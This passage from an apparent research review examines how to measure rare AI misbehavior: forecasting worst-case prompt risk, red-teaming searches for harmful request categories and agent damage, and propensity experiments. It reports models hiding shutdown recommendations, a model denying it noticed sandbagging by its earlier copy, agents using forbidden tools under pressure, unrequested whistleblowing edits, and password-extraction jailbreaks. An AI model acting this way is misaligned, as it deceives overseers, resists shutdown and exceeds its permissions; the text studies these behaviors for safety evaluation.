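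The researchers randomly divided the prompts into tests of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the larger set. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −log p. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The aggregate-risk forecasts went up to 500,000 prompts, which required drawing some prompts more than once.

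| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

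Part of the error comes from which prompts happen to be in the test. When the researchers averaged forecasts of the behavior's frequency from many random tests, the error fell from 0.8 to 0.38, but a developer with only one small test can't do this.

The line gave an underestimate in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues take 50% as the mark of an unbiased method. But even a perfect value of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n random prompts exceeds a level that one in n exceeds. By that standard, the line overestimates too often. Overestimates are the better error for a safety team, but the underestimates in the other third of cases can still be large.

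A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. For each substance, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 prompts, sampled 100 to 500 responses to each, and counted the responses containing a key term from the instructions. They kept only substances for which no prompt in a first batch of 100 produced such a response more than half the time. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming the worst test prompt would remain the worst gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3. These errors are small partly because a few hundred responses are too few to measure probabilities much below 1%, so a forecast could hardly be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

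### Tests on power-seeking and self-preservation

A separate set of experiments used prompts that were not designed to cause harm. Jones and colleagues had a model generate about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives an assistant, for fields such as sales, medicine and education. They combined these with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights or data elsewhere. In one question, the model must say whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option.

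The target model was again a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Many of these cases were easy because the test already contained a system prompt that led the model to choose the misaligned option more than half the time. When the test contained no such prompt, which is when a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

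The line had a much larger advantage for behavior frequency, with an average error of 1.05 orders of magnitude compared with 4.10. This suggests the extrapolation can work on ordinary-looking prompts as well as attacks. The behavior itself was less realistic, since a model that picks option A on a questionnaire may act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

### How the forecast goes wrong

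Schwarzer and Niekum identified a source of error that tends to make the line run high. The top score in a test of 1,000 counts as a 1-in-1,001 event, but it may really be a 1-in-300 event or a 1-in-10,000 event. These errors don't cancel on a logarithmic scale, where the average is closer to 1 in 1,800. The method therefore treats the top prompt as more common than it typically is, which makes the scores seem to climb faster than they do. With ten points, this raises the average forecast at any distance beyond the test.

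If the tail is curved, a straight-line forecast will be too high when scores grow more and more slowly among the rarest prompts, and too low when they grow faster and faster. Ten points are too few to show which is happening.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how many points such a check needs. The tail index, a number that describes the shape of a tail, is zero for the Gumbel pattern, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Zhou estimated it from the toxicity scores of model outputs. When the estimate used the 100 highest scores from 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 extreme points per model.

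By the same formula, an index estimated from ten points would have a standard error of about 0.3, which is enough to change the forecast a great deal. In the earlier example, suppose the line has the correct value and slope at the 1-in-1,000 prompt, but the tail index beyond it is 0.3 instead of zero. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have an elicitation probability of 63% instead of 10%. With an index of −0.3, it would be 1.3%. Zhou's larger samples give some support to the Gumbel assumption, since the index was close to zero for most of the models once the scores were on a suitable scale. But those scores measured how toxic a response was, and elicitation probabilities may have a different tail.

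The most dangerous error occurs when the test lacks a whole kind of prompt. Suppose D also contains a rare type of request, 1 in 10,000, to which the model responds badly half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these requests. In that case, the forecast would still be a 44% chance of at least one bad response in 100,000 prompts. The true chance would be above 99%, and the true frequency about ten times the forecast. Fitting the line differently to the other prompts could not correct this, because they contain no information about the missing type.

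Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment to include this problem. They told a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret, then tried to extract it with standard jailbreak templates and a few prompts optimized against the model. The optimized prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts of the highest leak probability were typically wrong by a factor of nearly 60.

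Forecasts from real prompts can be too low in the same way. In a second experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot and that the dataset's filters had marked as toxic. They forecast the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the median forecast was too low for at least some sizes of the larger set. At the worst size for each model, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend as models got bigger. This happened even though the test and the larger set were random draws from the same collection, which satisfied the method's main assumption.

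These tests contained only 44 prompts, so the ten points on the line covered nearly a quarter of each test and could hardly be called an extreme tail. Forecasts from larger tests were also biased. For a similar measure on Qwen3-0.6B, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. On several other measures, including response length, the forecasts were usually too high. A developer can't correct for the bias without knowing whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low for the model and behavior in question.

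Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a larger set, and train the model to reduce the error when the small test is used to forecast its behavior on the larger set. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. After their first attempt on the toxic prompts, the models answered ordinary questions with strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept normal answers and cut the squared error by a factor of about 3. The training needs scores for the large sets too, so it makes most sense for a developer who expects to make many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

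### Does the curve describe the model or the prompts?

Another objection, from Pernice and Aranguri, is that each point on the line is a different prompt, so the regular pattern may reflect how harmful a dataset's prompts are more than how the model behaves in a given situation. They regard the forecasting method as complementary to their own, which estimates the chance of a rare response to one fixed prompt.

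An experiment by Jones and colleagues supports the objection. They compared prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku to decide which model would find a worse prompt for the same money. In one comparison, switching from Haiku to Sonnet raised both the starting worst-query risk and the rate at which it climbed.

Work on repeated jailbreak attempts points the same way. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* is one of several attempts to predict how the share of successful attacks grows with the number of tries per request. <br>

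That 2026 paper estimates each request's success rate from a few tries, fits a distribution to those rates and uses that distribution to predict success over many more tries. But according to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), attack success doesn't follow one fixed power law, and a bend in the curve that earlier work reported could simply reflect a finite set of prompts and the hardest requests in it.

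The forecasts can still be correct despite this objection, because a developer who wants to know what next month's users will encounter has to account for the prompts they send. But the objection does mean that the slope isn't a fixed trait of the model, and that a forecast no longer applies once the prompts change.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model, but they did not study such changes. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test in the password experiment only from the mildest type of attack and the larger set from the other types, the typical error rose from a factor of nearly 60 to about 5,000. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions can have very different worst prompts even if they are almost identical by common measures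 of average difference.

Another concern is how far the forecasts must extrapolate. Jones and colleagues checked theirs over at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 prompts to nearly 100,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would span six orders of magnitude. They argue that this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but rarer kinds of prompt can appear with each further factor of ten. Angell and colleagues applied the same theory to unseen paraphrases with good results, but their unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set.

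The assumptions are easiest to defend when the test prompts come from the deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests and using the line to forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. The developer could then refit the line as new kinds of request arrive. This would still require measuring small probabilities on those requests, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that rare-event estimates like theirs could provide them.

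### Why optimized prompts can't go on the line

We can't add an investigator's best finds to the ten points, even though they have the highest elicitation probabilities anyone has seen, because each point needs both a score and the share of D that scores higher. In a random sample, a prompt's rank gives an estimate of that share, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 random prompts is roughly a 1-in-1,000 prompt. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 optimized attempts could be a 1-in-2,000 prompt or a 1-in-a-trillion prompt, and we can't tell which from its rank among the attempts.

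In the earlier example, suppose an optimizer finds, on its thousandth attempt, a prompt with an elicitation probability of one half. If the developer plots it as the worst of 1,000 ordinary prompts, replacing the one with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 10,000 prompts rises from 1% to 97%, even though neither the model nor its users have changed.

The prompts about dangerous substances were also attacks, but Jones and colleagues drew them independently from a model that had fixed instructions and did not learn from the target model's answers. Their forecasts therefore apply to an attacker who keeps drawing from the same source. Such forecasts can help in planning a search. Choosing between Sonnet and Haiku by forecast gave the better prompt writer 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor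 of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The developer can place the prompts an investigator finds on the line only by working out how rare they are in D. If the importance sampling weights D(x)/π(x) are known, the developer can use them to do this. But then there is little reason to extrapolate, because the developer can estimate the frequency of failures directly from a sample that already contains them.

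## Does the behavior persist when the prompt and the situation change?

A single prompt an investigator finds usually makes up a negligible share of real use, so the finding matters much more if similar prompts also produce the behavior. If the behavior depends on the exact wording, users who phrase the same request differently won't see it.

Persistence also helps show whether the model has a tendency at all. On the conditional view of propensity, a successful prompt shows how the model behaves under only one set of conditions. Researchers can test others by rewording the request or by changing details of the situation it describes, such as who will read an email or whether anyone is supervising.

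### Searching for categories of requests

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could raise a request's elicitation probability more than a thousandfold, so the result for one wording does not reliably predict the results for others. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of requests that often lead to bad responses. Each category is defined by a short description, such as "requests in Chinese that ask about family roles".

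They collected 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each by ten attributes covering topic, tone, style and format. They used these descriptions to train two small models, one that writes plausible categories and one that writes plausible messages within a given category. To score a category, the software writes 16 messages that fit it and sends each to the target model. Another model, trained to recognize violations of one of 12 principles, scores the responses, and the software averages the scores. The principles come from a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and include rules against sexism and against encouraging illegal acts.

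Rahn and colleagues tried two search methods. One uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to produce high-scoring categories, but leaves the message writer unchanged so the messages stay close to what people actually write. The other keeps a pool of the five worst exchanges found so far, has a language model describe what they have in common, and tests new messages that share some or all of those attributes. Many of the resulting categories consisted of explicit requests for bad behavior, so for some searches the researchers added a filter that gave such messages the lowest possible score.

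With 102,400 messages per search, both methods found categories with worse violations than random sampling did. For GPT-4.1-Mini and the rule against illegal acts, the highest-scoring category from random sampling averaged −1.6, compared with 2.4 and 2.1 for the two searches. A gap of 4 points between two responses means there is about a 98% chance that the judge would call the higher-scoring one the worse violation, but the scores don't measure how often the model breaks the rule.

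The filtered searches, which covered seven models, also found violations in response to innocent requests. When asked for a list of prison survival tools, GPT-4.1-Mini often included makeshift blades and lockpicks. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested ideas such as staging accidents for the insurance money when asked for "grey market" car businesses, which are unofficial but legal.

Rahn and colleagues measured a rate for one category of prompts, messages in Russian asking for a set number of honest drawbacks of Paris based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29% of its responses. The software wrote a new message for each response, so the rate is an average over many wordings, as the lower bound for a category of prompts requires. If 1 in 10 million requests were of this kind on a service that receives a billion requests a day, at least 29 users a day would get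 a response that describes migrants as a problem. The 1 in 10 million figure is invented, and the true share could be much smaller.

The behavior occurred less often outside the category. When Rahn and colleagues replaced one attribute at a time, for instance Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome, every replacement lowered the rate. They also removed attributes at random from Claude Opus 4.1's car-business category, and the average score fell steadily. Broader categories cover more requests but have lower rates.

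A search for the highest score doesn't account for how many requests a category covers. A category that makes up 1 in 100 million requests and fails 90% of the time adds 9 × 10⁻⁹ to the overall failure rate. One that makes up 1 in 100,000 and fails 2% of the time adds about 20 times as much. The reinforcement learning method in particular tended to find very narrow categories. One of its categories for GPT-4.1-Mini had more than ten attributes, including Spanish profanity and an instruction to be aggressive. Few users would probably send such a message.

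Some of the violations are also debatable. When asked for a chatty essay in Chinese about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote as someone remembering a childhood in China. This breaks the rule against claiming a life history, but someone who wants a chatty essay may well want a human narrator.

### Small changes to harmless tasks

Rewording can also make an agent cause damage nobody asked for. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. (This is not the Jones of the forecasting study.) Their tool, AutoElicit, starts with harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of such agents. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and a small change to the instruction that would make it more likely. The agent attempts the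 task, a judge reads the record of its actions, and the tool revises the wording and tries again. Realism rules keep the instruction close to what an ordinary user might write.

In one task, a user asked for an account with limited access to a server. When the request was reworded slightly, the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to break into. The altered instructions often elicit this kind of behavior by leaving out a safety requirement or giving the agent too much freedom.

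The researchers built 361 starting points, each pairing a possible harm with an altered instruction. AutoElicit elicited harm from Claude 4.5 Haiku on up to 72.5% of the starting points involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. A starting point counted as a success if the search eventually elicited harm from it, so these percentages depend on how many revisions the tool could try. A user who sent one of the original instructions once would presumably face a much lower risk.

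People then checked the successful instructions and confirmed 117 of them. Jones, Zhang and colleagues gave these to other leading agents and consistently found harmful behavior there too, so it is unlikely that the search had found only quirks of Claude 4.5 Haiku. The transfer is weaker evidence that the behavior would survive another rewording, because several agents could misread the same ambiguous sentence and all get a clearer version right. But people often write vague instructions, so a failure that depends on vagueness could affect more real use than one that depends on a strange string of symbols.

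### What Bloom's elicitation rate averages over

Bloom builds variation into the measurement itself, because it tests a model on many generated scenarios instead of one prompt. Write G(s) for the chance that the tool generates scenario s, and q(s) for the chance that a conversation based on s scores at least 7 out of 10. In the long run, the elicitation rate is

elicitation rate = Σ G(s) · q(s)

This has the same form as the frequency over D, but with the tool's scenarios in place of users' requests. The tool writes scenarios to bring out the behavior, so G gives the most weight to situations where the behavior is plausible. The simulated user also keeps going until the behavior appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A rate of 30% therefore means that the behavior appeared within the turn limit in 30% of conversations designed to elicit it.

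For their published results, Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, and the rates usually differed little between sets. This shows that the average over G is stable, but not that G resembles real use. Gupta and colleagues say they have no true prevalence to compare their rates with. Instead, they tested whether Bloom could distinguish an ordinary model from the same model with hidden instructions to behave oddly. It did so for nine of ten odd behaviors, all except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

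A 30% elicitation rate could mean that 30% of scenarios always elicit the behavior, or that every scenario elicits it 30% of the time. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some reliably elicited the behavior and some reliably failed, while those with middling average scores varied a lot from run to run. This is partly arithmetic, because a scenario can average close to 1 or 10 only if nearly all of its scores are near that end. But the scenarios that reliably elicited the behavior are still the best place to look for a behavior that persists, and a small change in the conversation could change the result in the middling ones.

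A large set of conversations can also cover few distinct scenarios. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains only ten distinct scenarios, each with four altered copies. If all five versions of a scenario always gave the same result, the 50 conversations would provide no more information than ten. If the behavior appeared in 30% of conversations, the standard error would then be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 50 independent scenarios.

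The results also depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios the same and changed only this model. For one of the planted oddities, GPT-5 produced a difference of only about 1 point between the altered and ordinary models, while the other simulated users produced about 6. A low rate from Bloom may therefore reflect an unconvincing simulated user. Comparisons between target models are more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as the rest of the setup stays the same.

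### Changing one factor at a time

A behavior that persists when the prompt is reworded could still depend on something in the situation. To find out what, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how often a behavior occurs as the scenario changes. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), they built 11 test environments in which a model has a chance to act against its users' wishes. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see and can hide one that recommends shutting the assistant down. In another, a spam filter can throw out a security alert about AI.

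The experiment varied 12 factors. Six were "strategic", meaning they affect whether the behavior would serve a goal the model might have. These include whether the model faces replacement, whether its aims conflict with those of the humans, and whether anyone will review its actions. The other six include instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text. The software set all 12 at random for each run and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models released in 2024 and 2025.

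If a model interferes with its shutdown in a scenario designed to provoke interference, it may have a tendency toward self-preservation, or a clever enough prompt may be able to push it into anything. Comparing how often it interferes with and without a threat can separate these explanations in a way that a single rate can't, because only the first predicts more interference under threat.

Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

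P(behavior) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor at its current setting, which multiplies the odds of the behavior by exp(c). They fitted the equation by Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each estimate, and started from assumptions that favored no particular result.

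Goal conflict and an explicitly stated goal had the largest effects among the strategic factors, each multiplying the odds by roughly 1.5. An increase of that size would raise a 2% rate to 3%, or a 50% rate to 60%. Both factors together would raise the 2% rate to about 4.4%. Instructions had comparable effects, and the rate fell when the prompt told the model not to do things humans would disapprove of.

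Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the equation's fit to the data. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 points, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 points if they enter the equation first and 50 if they enter last, so their share is the average, 55 out of 100. In the real data, this share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most models. UK AISI acknowledges that the split might have been different with other factors.

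The direction of the effects is better evidence of a tendency than their size. In 92% of the combinations of model and environment where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, the behavior became more common. A coincidence of wording in one scenario would not produce such a consistent result. By contrast, more irrelevant text made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often.

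### Choosing a scenario because it works

These comparisons are easy to get wrong, because researchers usually have to search for a scenario that produces the behavior before they can study it. If they pick a scenario because it shows an effect and then measure the effect on that same scenario, they will overestimate it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis.

Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model faces shutdown, and the true rate of the behavior is 5% in all of them, with or without the threat. The researcher runs each version 20 times and keeps the one that produces the behavior most often. That version has a 79% chance of producing it at least three times, for an apparent rate of 15% or more. When the researcher removes the threat and runs the version again, the rate will probably fall back toward 5%, and the threat will seem to have at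 least tripled it.

Running the chosen version again with the threat in place would expose this mistake, but not a subtler one. The chosen version may really have a rate of 15%, but only because its details happen to elicit the behavior in combination. Removing the threat would then lower the rate, but so might changing the date or the company's name. To show that the threat matters, the researcher would have to find that removing it lowers the rate more than an irrelevant change does.

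Järviniemi and colleagues also had to tune their scenarios, because the first versions typically produced no misbehavior. But they tested each revision on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, aiming to raise the average rate of misbehavior across all combinations. The tuning therefore didn't favor scenarios with a threat over those without one. They think this makes the comparison between factors sound, but they don't know how well the results carry over to scenarios that nobody tuned.

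The test on the Paris category had no such protection. Rahn and colleagues' search selected the combination of Russian, Paris and tourists because it scored well, so we should expect almost any replacement to lower the rate. The drop is good evidence that the search found a local peak, but weaker evidence that the Russian language is specially connected to the behavior.

### Several motives for the same action

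Changing one factor at a time can also make a behavior seem less dependent on the situation than it is. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues study "model incrimination", which means finding out why a model did something suspicious. In their main example, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has to improve a fundraising email to investors. While reading the company's files, it learns that the main customer uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model adds a warning to the email, which the researchers count as whistleblowing.

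When they replaced the file with one that raised no concerns, the rate fell to zero. They then removed parts of the original file to see which ones mattered. Removing the ethical problem lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, while removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by only about 10 percentage points each. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several of these together. A researcher who had removed only the ethical problem would have seen the model still blow the whistle about a third of the time, and might have concluded that it has a general tendency to do so.

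A strong motive can also hide the effect of a weaker one. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After the researchers removed several other motives, including a hint that the email was misleading, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The move divided the odds by about 1.3 in the original scenario and by about 7.6 in the reduced one. The equation that Järviniemi and colleagues used gives each factor a single multiplier, so it would average over a difference like this.

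The recipient of the email mattered even more than the ethical problem. Singh and colleagues kept the files the same and changed only the person who would receive it:

| Recipient | Share of runs with whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| Company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| Company considering a takeover | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

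If the aim were simply to expose the surveillance, a reporter or a regulator should have been a better choice than an investor. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model mostly warns people who could lose money by acting on incomplete information. Relevance may also explain part of the pattern, since a customer is an odd subject for an email to a landlord. Either way, Kimi K2.5's 65% whistleblowing rate applies to one recipient, and a small change to the scenario would have given 88% or 11%.

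The model's explanations matched the experimental results poorly. When the researchers required a reason for each edit, the model in the whistleblowing runs cited investor protection 100% of the time, legal compliance 97% and ethics 84%. But removing ethics, the least cited of the three, had the largest effect. A forced ranking matched the experiments more closely, with the model most often placing human rights first.

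In another environment, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, takes a math test and finds a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made the questions too easy so that no one could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. Asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a human whistleblower who had done the same thing for the same reason, the rate fell to 7.4%, while for other models it fell by half at most. The potential harm was the same in both versions, so R1's denials seem to have depended mostly on the note coming from a copy of itself, a cause few people would have guessed.

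In its written reasoning, R1 often argued that it should act consistently with its earlier copy. It doubted the two notes about equally often, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that it trusts its own notes more. When the researchers made the software regenerate any sentence about the earlier copy's identity, the rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This suggests that the reasoning contributed to the behavior, though it can't account for all of it. R1 still tended to be consistent when the reason for the tampering was surveillance or the model's own retirement instead of weapons.

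### Pressure and repeated chances

Some behaviors appear only when the model has trouble finishing its task. *PropensityBench* tests this with 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure, including time, money, and threats to the model itself. The agent has a safe tool that fails and a forbidden tool. If it hasn't switched to the forbidden tool after up to 12 turns, it receives a message that raises the pressure, for example by moving a deadline closer. There are 12 such messages, each more severe than the last and often from a more senior person.

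Without pressure, most models rarely used the forbidden tool. OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2.2% of scenarios, though Qwen3 8B did so in 57.8%. By the end of the 12 messages, the models had used it in an average of 46.9% of scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0%. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure weakens the effect of safety training.

The score counts a scenario as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool even once, which makes the rise hard to interpret. A run with all 12 messages gives the agent 13 stages at which it can fail, compared with one in a run without pressure. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the tool at each stage would fail 5% of the runs without pressure and 49% of the runs with all 12 messages, even if the messages had no effect. Comparing the results with runs that had 12 neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from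 the effect of repeated chances. Sehwag and colleagues have some evidence for pressure, because many of the failures came immediately after the first message. They also recorded the stage at which each failure occurred, which is more useful than the final score to a developer who wants to know how the failure rate changes with pressure.

The repeated chances may be realistic for a developer, because an agent that works all night on a failing task also gets many chances to break a rule. But the result is then a rate per long, frustrating job and can't be used as a rate per request.

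### Measuring a propensity as a position on a scale

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as a stable trait and propose a formula for measuring it. In standard models of ability, which come from educational testing, more ability always helps, but a language model can have too much or too little of a propensity.

Suppose a question offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, and the right answer is the one with the highest expected value. That is the second option, worth $15 on average. A very cautious model will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. The model answers correctly if its risk aversion lies within a band, which for this question runs from −3 (reckless) to 1 (slightly cautious). Write θ for the model's position on the scale and l and u for the lower and upper ends of the band. Then

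P(correct) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first σ is small if θ is too low, and the second is small if θ is too high. The constant A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and a controls how sharply it falls at the ends. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a larger for narrow bands, so that the probability at each end stays near one half:

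a = a₀ + exp(1/r) − 1

Here a₀ is the basic sharpness and r is half the width of the band. In the example, r is 2, and if a₀ is 1, a is 1.65. A model at −1 always answers correctly, and the probability of a correct answer falls to 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. If the band has no upper end, the second σ is always 1, and the equation becomes the standard one for ability.

To measure θ, the researchers had GPT-4.1 assign a band to each question using a written guide. They then chose the θ that made the tested model's right and wrong answers most probable. They did this for risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). Each propensity had about 250 questions, which were easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect the propensity.

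To test whether the method could detect a known change, the researchers told 12 models to adopt each propensity at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and compared the requested levels with the measured ones. The correlation was 0.9 or higher in most cases. One exception was Nemotron on introversion, at 0.12, where the model may have ignored the instruction or the questions may have failed to detect its effect. The high correlations are good evidence that θ measures something real, but they also cast some doubt on the idea of a stable trait, because changing the system prompt could move most models from one end of the scale to the other.

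A harder test was whether propensities improve predictions on other tasks. The researchers trained a classifier to use the abilities each question requires to predict whether a model would answer it correctly, then added the bands for three of the propensities. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. On six existing benchmarks, adding the bands raised this score by 0.019 when the classifier was tested on a benchmark it hadn't seen, and 10 of the 12 models showed a gain. When the training data included the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

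These improvements are small, and they are only indirect evidence of a trait. The added information describes the questions, so the gain shows that it helps to know which tendencies a question calls on. The evidence would be stronger if the θ measured on one set of questions predicted how often the model fails on another. The method also hasn't been tested on the behaviors that safety researchers worry about most. Almost nobody would worry about a preference for red, and the questions about risk have a correct answer that a model can work out.

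### A goal, a reaction or a misunderstanding

Researchers can agree that a behavior persists and still disagree about what it reveals. A model that repeatedly hides messages about its own replacement may be trying to avoid being replaced, imitating the kind of story that the scenario resembles, or misunderstanding what the user wanted. Each explanation implies that different changes would stop the behavior.

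If a model is pursuing a goal, its behavior should depend on whether the action would work. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether it would, and the rate of the behavior changed little. They take this as some evidence that models respond more to the dramatic parts of a scenario than to the consequences of their actions. But they described the conflicts and threats at length and only hinted at whether the action would succeed, so the models may not have inferred it.

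If the model has misunderstood, clearer instructions should help, and they did. Misunderstanding fits the AutoElicit results, where vague instructions led to damage. It fits *PropensityBench* much less well, because the rules there name the forbidden tool and explain the harm it would do. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models about these tools, the models called them unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, so they broke a rule they knew. The model o4-mini failed much more often when the tool had a harmless name, which suggests that knowing a rule and applying it are separate steps, and that applying it depends on surface cues.

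Requests for a timeline of future technology were much more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a list. Rahn and colleagues suspect that this comes from how models are trained, rather than from a goal or a misunderstanding. Developers train models on many separate datasets, and a model may pick up accidental links between a language, a format and a type of content. An ambition to rule would not explain why the format made a difference.

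Even a large and consistent effect can have an innocent explanation. Goal conflict had an especially strong effect on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, mostly because of an environment in which a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict but often didn't when there was one, which counted as misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, as a cautious human assistant might in a tense situation.

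UK AISI's blog post concludes that the results support reading earlier one-off cases as partly "indicative of genuine misalignment". But the institute's paper avoids the word "misaligned" for the behavior it measures and says that the work provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions. The paper's caution seems right to us, since we would expect a higher rate under goal conflict from a model with its own goals, but also from one that asks more questions when people disagree.

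A developer who only wants to know how often the behavior occurs over a known set of requests doesn't need to settle the dispute, because a bad response affects users the same way whatever caused it. The cause matters for requests outside that set. If the chip-purchase result comes from caution, telling the model when to proceed without asking should also fix the behavior in other tense situations. If it comes from a goal, the same instruction might fix what the model does with the email but not stop it from obstructing the purchase in some other way. The developer could test this by giving the instruction and then offering the model a different way to interfere.

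## Do rates found in tests match behavior in real use?

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts real behavior is to record a forecast of how often the behavior will occur, release the model, and count how often it does. OpenAI has done this for several of the models behind ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the forecasting method, which replays old conversations with a new model.

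### Replaying real conversations

The software picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a judge checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. The share of replies that show a behavior is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The reference distribution D is therefore a sample of real use, and nobody searches it for prompts that elicit misbehavior.

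The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of real use.

After each release, the researchers ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model. Across 60 comparisons (20 behaviors in three releases), forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. One of the best forecasts concerned false statements about tool results. GPT-5.2 made them in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for its successor, GPT-5.4, was 198 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 207.

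The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. They analyzed the other two releases in hindsight.

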